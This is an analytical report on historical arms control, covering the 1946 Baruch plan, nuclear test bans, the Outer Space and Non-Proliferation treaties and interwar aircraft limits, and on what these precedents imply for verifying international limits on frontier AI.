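Having a substitute most clearly affected how much verification a government demanded. The United States accepted a ban on biological weapons that it knew it could not verify, because cheating would not put it in much more danger. It valued chemical weapons more, and held out for inspections until the Soviet Union accepted them in the late 1980s. Good inspections can therefore partly make up for the lack of a substitute. The biological and chemical weapons conventions do not show whether inspections could make up for it entirely, because neither covered a weapon that the major powers still considered essential.

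## Whether major powers have ever agreed to stop developing a weapon

In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed that every country, including itself, give up developing the atomic bomb. It considered the bomb essential, unlike the germ weapons it gave up in 1969. Many current proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would also restrict what states may develop, not just what they deploy. The 1946 proposal is the closest a major power has come to offering that kind of limit, and it failed. Later agreements on nuclear tests, weapons in orbit and the spread of the bomb required less of the major powers.

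### Why inspectors would not be enough

The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its physicist. The group's plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants first considered banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban, but they unanimously concluded that this could not provide security.

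Their main reason was that producing fuel for a power station and producing explosive for a bomb involve much the same steps. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. They would also have to watch every route from the mine to the weapon and keep track of individual scientists, probably including students. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors.

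The inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. Yet few good scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work. A country that feared its rivals were cheating would also have a strong reason to cheat too.

The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would then look for uranium mines and enrichment plants outside the Authority's control, any of which would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

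The plan would have ended national development of the bomb but not all development, because the Authority would have kept studying explosives so that it could recognise what a violator might attempt.

The consultants also wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if the plan collapsed, no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its own territory. But this would have shortened the time a country needed to build a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, thought another country might need several years to build one from nothing. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

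Two of the plan's technical assumptions also turned out to be wrong. The consultants believed they could "denature" bomb material, making it useless for weapons but still good for reactors. This was not technically possible, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. By the 1950s, uranium had proved more abundant than experts had thought, which made a monopoly on the mines unworkable, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. The consultants had, however, expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

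### Who would disarm first

Baruch, a financier, kept most of the plan but added swift penalties that no great power could veto. The consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing controls afterwards. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, gives the deadlines in his draft treaty.

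| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could research atomic explosives? | Only the Authority | Only the Authority | No specific limit; the ban covered making, holding and using bombs |
| When would the United States give up its bombs? | At a later stage, with no date set | Once controls and penalties were working | Within three months |
| Who would punish violators? | Left open | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council, with the veto |

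The veto caused the most heated dispute, but Zaidi and Dafoe think it probably had no strategic value, because if the agreement broke down, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, whatever the voting rules.

The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, including the Soviet Union's. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium ore, and that the United States wanted information on both before deciding whether to continue. After the survey, the United States could have abandoned the plan and kept both its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could reliably find out whether the Soviet Union was building any.

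In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the 1946 plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each probably have been enough to produce the failure. One was the trade-off between transparency and security: inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed more of the Soviet Union than Stalin was willing to reveal.

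But safer inspections probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs.

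Soviet archives record one apparent concession, Stalin's agreement in November 1946 to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. But a scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether, so the change may have been for show. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that the documents do not show that Soviet leaders thought agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones.

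American support was also weak. The United States was rapidly demobilising its army and counted on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the country could give up the bomb only if someone first found a way to outlaw war. Many officials also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they did not see an arms race as an urgent threat.

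This is the best single example supporting the no-substitute view. Neither government had anything else that could do what the bomb did, and neither was willing to go without it. But the example also fits the other sceptical theories, because inspections were dangerous and each side proposed terms that favoured itself.

Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential but incomplete explanation for the failure to reach an agreement. He also criticised Washington for not approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level. Better diplomacy might have produced a fairer sequence of steps, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt it would have produced an agreement. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as military parity or less conflict over Europe and Asia.

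### Three inspections or seven

Governments next tried to restrict nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and, within two months, exploded the largest bomb ever built. The pause had done little to stop the Soviet Union from preparing new designs.

By early 1963 the superpowers were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about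 inspection procedures.

Suppose that 50 earthquakes a year looked like possible explosions, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a real test. They would have about a 6 per cent chance of catching a single hidden test with three inspections a year, and 14 per cent with seven. If a country hid ten tests in one year, the chance of catching at least one would be 43 per cent with three inspections and 74 per cent with seven. Neither quota would reliably catch a single test, but seven inspections would make hiding a series of tests much riskier.

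Opponents of a ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but its success depended on the rock and on whether other countries detected the digging. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties.

The negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout and made very large bombs harder to test, but weapons development continued underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing.

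### The test ban that never came into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for its verification system before governments agreed on the treaty. The system now has more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories worldwide.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can come into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and China has signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

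Most nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing. The last Soviet test was in 1990, the last American one in 1992, and the last French and Chinese ones in 1996. As of early 2026, North Korea was the only country to have openly tested since India and Pakistan in 1998, and its most recent test was in 2017.

This restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

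In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 and of muffling tests to hide them. China denied it. The test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but the network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller explosion could escape notice, which has revived the early-1960s dispute over muffled tests.

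### How much a test ban slows development

A test ban hardly affects the simplest bombs. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Compact hydrogen bombs are much harder to get right, and all five recognised nuclear powers relied on tests to develop theirs.

Under a test ban, a country that already has tested designs can keep building them. It can check ageing warheads with supercomputers and with "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has used these methods to rebuild several types of warhead since 1992. Such a country can also design new weapons similar to earlier ones, but it would have less confidence in a radically new design. A test ban therefore slows the development of radically new weapons but does little to weaken an existing arsenal.

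The ban also favours countries with more test data. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45. France and China each completed a final series of tests in 1996 before signing the treaty, which suggests they first collected the data they thought they needed.

Even so, the American moratorium on nuclear testing changed what the country did. Congress imposed it in 1992 against the wishes of President George H.W. Bush's administration, and engineers in Nevada abandoned a test they had already begun to set up. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, who ask what a state would have done otherwise, this was a real limit on development, and it has lasted more than thirty years. But it does not refute Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim, because the United States kept thousands of tested warheads that could do the same job as new ones.

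### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was less demanding because it restricts where countries put nuclear weapons, not what they develop. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the treaty needed little verification because activity in space is easy to see. They add that it made exceptions where weapons in space might be useful. For example, it allows long-range missiles to pass through space on the way to their targets.

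The claim that weapons in orbit seemed useless is mostly right, but the Soviet Union was less sure of this than the United States. While diplomats negotiated the treaty, Soviet engineers were testing a missile that could put a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circle. The missile could approach the United States from the south, which American radars did not cover. The United States decided that the system did not break the treaty, since the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests carried no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept the system in service from 1969 until 1983.

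In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. Even if the officials were right, Russia would not break the Outer Space Treaty until it put the weapon into orbit. By then the slowest part of the work would be over, and other countries would have little time to respond.

### The bargain that limits other countries

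The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 restricts nuclear weapons development, but mainly by countries it does not recognise as nuclear powers. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. France and China did not join until 1992.

The five promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries build them. They also agreed to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they got access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build the bomb either. Many also had American or Soviet protection, although the treaty did not provide it.

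The nuclear powers gave up fairly little. The disarmament clause has no deadline, and the world's nuclear stockpile nearly doubled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. But to get Soviet agreement to the ban on transfers, the United States dropped plans for a nuclear fleet that it would have owned jointly with West Germany and other allies.

Only three of today's nine nuclear powers acquired the bomb after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Export controls and the threat of sanctions also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

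Sceptics accept this precedent because it let the strongest countries keep their weapons while limiting everyone else. Trager proposes a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, in which a few countries could develop them and would police their spread to protect their own special status.

Such a regime still needs constant effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that powerful states are tempted to overlook violations by their friends, and that exporters press for looser rules as the danger seems to fade. Civilian help can also contribute to a weapons program. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

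A few countries gave up nuclear weapons without a formal ally to protect them, which makes their cases harder for sceptics to dismiss. Neutral Sweden abandoned a serious weapons programme and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though its leaders privately expected American help in a war. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, but the threats on its borders were fading and its white government was preparing to give up power. Neither country was competing with a nuclear rival of similar strength.

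### The offer that Washington never made

Major powers have accepted limits on developing weapons they thought they could do without, such as germ weapons, and on refining weapons they already had, as with the test bans. The 1972 missile-defence treaty also restricted the development of some systems that nobody could yet build. But no group of major powers has agreed to stop before building a weapon that they expected to be decisive and had no substitute for.

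The 1946 plan tested such a limit only under poor conditions, since one side already had the bomb and the other was determined to catch up. It doesn't show what would happen if neither rival had the weapon yet and each could detect the other's progress from outside.

The hydrogen bomb came closer to those conditions. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer and the other scientists advising the American Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme to build one. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors, because a hydrogen bomb would need a test, which would leave traces in the air. They added that if the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

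President Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950 without proposing the pledge to Moscow, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was well informed, but he was writing about a unilateral pause and took no part in Stalin's decisions. Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered an offer of a mutual ban.

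## How military or commercial character changes the prospects

The consultants of 1946 concluded that inspectors could not enforce a ban on the bomb, partly because civilian and military nuclear work overlap. Yet most governments later let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to try to explain why such overlap ruins some agreements and only complicates others.

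### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the weapon looks like, whether its makers need special equipment, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. A battleship is recognisably military because of its heavy guns and armour, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons, as Daley points out.

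Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's armed forces and civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. Nuclear technology is weakly integrated because it is expensive, has only a few specialised uses and is usually housed at separate sites.

An agreement needs more monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is widely used across a country's military and civilian industries, inspectors also learn more than they came to check. For example, an inspector who visits a drone factory to confirm that it makes no armed drones may also learn how the country builds its other military drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how a commercial rival designs its power systems.

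The table shows what Vaynman and Volpe expect from each combination. The numbers count the historical episodes they placed in each cell.

| | Niche | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with little need for inspections and little risk from them (2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970) | Modest prospects, with states relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (16, including warships and aircraft) |
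| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections that states can tolerate (6, including nuclear and chemical technology) | A "dead zone", where agreements need inspections that states cannot safely allow (5, including drones and cyber weapons) |

The worked example for Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the two properties combine. A deal over the slower weapon needed about a 16 per cent chance of detecting cheating, and it survived as long as inspections did not raise the value of a conflict to the monitor from 13 to more than 16. Suppose the detection requirement stays fixed, and that meeting it takes one inspection when the technology is easy to distinguish and four when it is not. Suppose also that each inspection raises the value of a conflict by 0.2 for a niche technology and by 1 for an integrated one. For a niche technology, the value rises to 13.2 if it is easy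 to distinguish and 13.8 if it is not, so the deal survives in both cases. The deal also survives for an integrated technology that is easy to distinguish, where the value rises to 14. In the dead zone, where the technology is integrated and hard to distinguish, the value reaches 17 and the deal fails.

### What the dataset shows

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon, or as a vehicle for one, since about 1760. They drew candidates from existing lists and checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed category over time. For each, they wrote a case study, scored both properties as high or low, and looked for attempts at agreement and for signs that negotiators worried about detection or exposure.

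The dead zone, where technologies are widely used by both militaries and civilians and the two uses are hard to tell apart, contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. States limited many of the technologies that were as widely used but had military and civilian uses that were easy to tell apart, usually in ways that protected their secrets. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

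These results support the theory less strongly than they first appear to. The best cell contains only two episodes. The coders almost certainly knew which technologies states had limited, which may have influenced their scores. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention in the theory's favour because nobody can verify compliance with it. If a badly monitored agreement in the dead zone supports the theory as well as no agreement does, only a well-monitored agreement there could count against it. Vaynman and Volpe also deliberately leave aside whether governments want a limit, so the theory describes one obstacle among several.

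### Why governments limited battleships but not aircraft

The powers that capped battleships in 1922 also discussed limits on armies and air forces, both then and at later conferences, but agreed on none. Battleships had no civilian equivalent, while air forces drew on factories and mechanics that could also serve airlines. In 1921 British officials noted "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation", according to Coe and Vaynman.

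Governments feared that a rival might cheat by using its civil aviation to sustain a hidden air force in peacetime, or by turning airliners into bombers when war began. Conversion was probably most practical in the 1920s, when airlines and anyone planning to bomb a distant city both wanted large aircraft that could carry heavy loads a long way. Fighters were harder to improvise because they needed speed and agility. Combat aircraft became more specialised in the 1930s, which made airliners poorer substitutes.

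Photographs could help a government estimate a rival's existing air strength, but they showed little about the rival's reserves or how many aircraft its industry could build after mobilising. The United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where civilian industry ended and military use began.

Armies posed a similar difficulty, since civilians could become soldiers. British officials said they had to regard every German man of military age as a potential soldier. They also noted that conscription gave France many skilled mechanics whom it could move into its air force in an emergency.

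Inspectors could have helped, and the Allies had already tried them in Germany after its defeat. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials thought this supervision had worked. The appendix to Vaynman and Volpe gives a less favorable account. Many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and inspectors struggled to tell machines for making guns from general-purpose ones. The firm Rheinmetall disguised its artillery production as railway work. Inspectors had to keep returning without warning, and Germany was in no position to refuse them.

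France insisted on inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, and Britain was in a position to refuse. Cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933 show that British ministers and officials objected because what they most wanted to keep secret was Britain's own weakness. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also guaranteed France against a German attack in the Locarno treaty of 1925, and it feared that the French would lose faith in the guarantee if they saw how little Britain had to back it up.

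These private papers are strong evidence that the trade-off between transparency and security shaped British policy, but they do not show that safer inspections would have produced a treaty. No inspection scheme could have settled the dispute between France and Germany. France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, while Germany wanted equality and walked out of the disarmament conference in October 1933.

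The case also reveals a problem in the dataset. Vaynman and Volpe score aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020, and their review of agreements on aircraft omits the interwar failure. Coe and Vaynman had earlier attributed that failure to the difficulty of telling civilian from military aviation. Both can be right, because a finished bomber is easy to recognise, while an industry that could produce a thousand of them is hard to tell from a civilian one. How easily a technology can be distinguished therefore depends on whether a treaty limits existing weapons or the capacity to make more.

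### How commerce both hinders and helps

Commercial use makes a limit harder to enforce because cheaters can disguise banned work as legitimate business. It also makes the limit more expensive, since a rule against the weapon may restrict profitable products and inspectors may pass trade secrets to competitors. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. However, they mentioned no danger to secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also recognised that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

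West Germany's acceptance of inspections fits Coe and Vaynman's point that privately run plants have fewer military secrets to expose. A government can also order a company to admit inspectors, whereas its generals can object that inspections endanger the country.

Companies sometimes have their own reasons to cooperate, and Vaynman and Volpe describe three in a 2025 chapter for Perry World House. First, some buyers pay more for certified goods, such as timber from well-managed forests. Second, firms may fear exclusion from a market. American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Third, governments can provide help that firms cannot easily replace, such as the customs checks that keep diamonds from conflict zones out of legal trade.

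These examples show that firms will put up with certification and inspection to protect their sales. But none of these firms had to stop developing its most valuable product, which a cap on frontier AI might require.

Whether commerce helps or hinders arms control on balance depends largely on how much the armed forces use the same technology. Chemistry is used throughout the civilian economy, but only a few military units specialised in chemical weapons. Negotiators could therefore concentrate on protecting trade secrets, and they agreed on inspections that did so. Protecting military secrets during inspections is much harder when the armed forces use a technology for nearly everything.

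### When armed forces adopt a commercial technology

The prospects for limiting a technology can worsen, as they did for satellites. In the 1960s satellites had only a few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what each Soviet one was for. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons from orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. During the 1970s armed forces came to depend on satellites for surveillance, navigation and precise strikes, while companies began selling satellite services. Spacecraft also became able to dock with other spacecraft, and a vehicle capable of repairing a satellite could also be used for sabotage.

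Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans regarded it as civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could expose information at an unacceptable risk to national security. Verification may not have been its only objection, since it was by then exploring defences in space and had reasons to avoid new limits there.

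As a technology becomes more military, governments tend to exempt more of it from ordinary oversight. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption would seriously weaken an arms agreement, because a state could move forbidden work to exempt sites.

Militarisation can occasionally make a technology's military and civilian uses easier to distinguish. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space rockets and long-range missiles, so a freeze on missiles would have required inspections of both. The Soviet armed forces then moved their missiles into hardened silos, while the space programme built larger rockets and launched them from well-known sites. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart.

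Vaynman and Volpe think that, before the SALT talks, this change removed the problem of telling missiles from space rockets more than better satellites did. That makes it a third possible explanation for the success of SALT I, alongside satellites and parity, and the effects of the three are equally hard to separate.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the same systems serve civilians and soldiers, and checking how a state uses them might expose algorithms, training data and plans that matter far beyond the agreement. In their 2025 chapter, they call proposals for an AI version of the nuclear inspectorate "fundamentally flawed", because nuclear inspectors could visit a reactor without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces, while AI inspectors might learn a great deal.

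However, some parts of AI fit the dead zone better than others. The table shows how the two properties apply to each part.

| Part of AI | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | Likely place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | The sites are visible, but their use is not | High | Dead zone if the rule depends on purpose; closer to warships if it caps size |
| Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | No, because the same file can serve both | High | Dead zone |
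| Algorithms | No, because ideas leave little physical trace | High | Dead zone |
| Military applications | Sometimes; a missile is obvious, a cyber tool is not | Mostly high | Depends on the weapon |

The disagreement is sharpest over data centres. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. Miles Brundage, writing in the Perry World House collection, agrees that outsiders can track large concentrations of computing power but doubts they can tell whether the work is civilian or military. Daley says frontier computing falls awkwardly between missile silos and biotechnology. It needs large installations that use a lot of electricity, but one cluster may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces.

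Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluding that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Trager is also one of the sceptics who found no clear precedent for limiting an irreplaceable technology, so he does not regard verification as the only obstacle.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether an inspector could tell military AI from civilian AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that inspectors would not need to make that distinction if a cap applied to every training run above a certain size. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, such a cap would move data centres from the "dead zone" to the category that includes warships, where states have often reached agreements.

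A cap on the size of training runs would stop valuable civilian work along with military work, and it would not reduce integration. Daley warns that a monitor who checks the size of training runs might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work.

Model weights and algorithms are harder cases than chips. Someone can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage, and nothing in the file shows who will use it or why. Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips, so even a perfect count of a country's chips would not show exactly what it could build.

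Military applications vary most in how easily they can be recognised. An anti-ship missile is recognisable whatever software guides it, but AI may make other weapons harder to spot. An autonomous warship needs no crew quarters, so a cargo vessel fitted with missile launchers could pass for a merchant ship. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to shorten the time needed to convert civilian equipment to military use, so a fleet of farm drones might be ready for battle in hours instead of months.

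Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, instead divides technologies into kinetic and non-kinetic. Kinetic technologies, such as aircraft and nuclear weapons, do physical damage and have sometimes led to binding treaties. Non-kinetic ones, such as the internet and automation, have led to informal cooperation at best, and Dumbacher expects the same of advanced AI. Both categories have exceptions. Dumbacher lists radio frequencies as non-kinetic, but the rules on them are part of a binding treaty. Autonomous weapons are listed as kinetic but have only a political declaration. The division is also hard to apply to data centres, which are physical but produce information.

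Opponents of AI arms control argue that inspectors would have nothing to count. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) describes the real competition as one over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. Inspectors can count chips and factories, so the objection is weaker against limits on inputs.

### Marking military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable as military, instead of trying to cap AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to produce explanations of their decisions that people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members.

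Some analysts take the divergence of missiles and space rockets as a sign that policy can create visible differences between military and civilian technology. But armed forces put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, so the visible difference required nothing extra of them. Watermarking military AI gives a state no comparable military benefit. It also identifies only the systems a state chooses to mark. A government that wanted to cheat could run an unmarked commercial model in a weapon, and its rivals would again have to find military software that looks civilian.

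The paper acknowledges that the scheme works only if the first country to build human-level AI does not gain a large enough advantage to eliminate its rivals, disguising weapons does not bring large or lasting benefits, and the rules do not expose damaging company secrets. Sceptics of AI agreements doubt the first condition in particular.

### From company product to state asset

The cartel proposal also assumes that companies will keep leading AI development and announcing their breakthroughs. As evidence of this openness, the 2025 chapter cites Anthropic's November 2024 announcement that its Claude model was running in a top-secret environment to help the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons evaluate risks. But the example is also evidence of secrecy, because outsiders knew that a commercial model had entered a classified nuclear programme but could not observe its work there.

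Brundage expected commercial and government AI development to move closer together. He predicted that companies would stay in the lead but receive more government help, including security assistance, subsidies and faster approval of data centres, and that some agencies would obtain their own frontier systems.

Several accounts from 2026 describe the United States and China moving in this direction. NIPP notes that both governments issued formal statements of intent on AI in late July 2025 and describes the competition as one between national industrial bases. CIGI likewise reported a retreat from restraint on military AI. In August, Daley treated the mixing of commercial, intelligence and military work in one cluster as a basic problem for any monitoring scheme.

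This evidence shows more clearly that governments are steering AI and using it militarily than that they are taking control of the companies. Daley still expects laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers to carry out much of any agreement. But inspections can become harder long before a government owns a laboratory. A single classified customer may justify keeping foreign inspectors out of a data centre, even if nearly all the centre's other work is commercial.

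Governments can most safely open data centres to inspectors while the work inside is mainly commercial, but they then have less military reason to seek a limit. Vaynman and Volpe make a similar point about semiconductors and powerful computers, which they left out of their dataset. A quick coding put both in the dead zone, but they warn against treating the lack of treaties as support for their theory, because states had seen little to gain from limiting such general technologies. If AI's military importance gives governments a reason to seek limits, it will also give them more to hide.

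## Whether AI is essential and irreplaceable, and what the two governments have accepted

Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning about irreplaceable weapons applies to AI only if AI is irreplaceable. For AI to be replaceable, a country that fell behind in it would need other ways to analyse intelligence, choose targets and defend its networks, or a nuclear arsenal that made falling behind tolerable. Experts disagree about whether either would be enough. The commitments the American and Chinese governments have made so far give some idea of what each would give up.

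### Why AI might have no substitute

AI would be hard to replace because it has many uses. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist writing in War on the Rocks (2026), lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous movement and routine office work. An army that gave up AI could hire more analysts or buy more missiles, but each would replace only part of what AI did. Hydrogen bombs could replace germ weapons because germ weapons had one main use.

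AI may also speed up the design and production of other weapons. In the Perry World House collection of September 2025, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A country that gave up such systems while its rival kept them would fall behind in software, engineering and logistics. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps assumed that AI with human-level generality was 15 to 30 years away, but progress since then has been much closer to the pace Brundage predicted.

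A lead in AI might also grow. Suppose that one country's systems are seven months ahead, which is Finke's estimate of the American lead, and that both countries' systems double in capability every seven months. The leader's systems will stay twice as capable as its rival's. But if the leader uses AI to speed up its own research and starts doubling every three and a half months, while the rival's pace stays the same, the leader's systems will be eight times as capable as the rival's after 14 months.

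Brundage thinks the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models. Such theft would keep other countries close behind, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to adapt and run the stolen models.

### What nuclear weapons could replace

James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that a country can tolerate being behind in AI as long as it can still destroy its enemy's cities. A country used to have to defeat an enemy's army, in most cases, before it could threaten the enemy's population, but nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population, a tiny economy and far fewer warheads, but the United States cannot safely invade it.

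Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and strength usually decide the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

AI could undo this only by enabling a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a defence that stopped nearly every warhead. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even with AI far more capable than people. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, without having tested the whole operation.

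Suppose the enemy has 100 such targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each target to 99.9 per cent still leaves almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives.

But the chances may not be independent, because a cyber attack on the enemy's command network could stop many weapons at once. Fearon replies that governments can isolate nuclear networks from other computers more rigorously, and that the enemy would recover unless the attacker quickly followed up with a physical strike or overthrew the enemy's government. He concedes that he has no answer if AI could manipulate or blackmail the people who run those networks.

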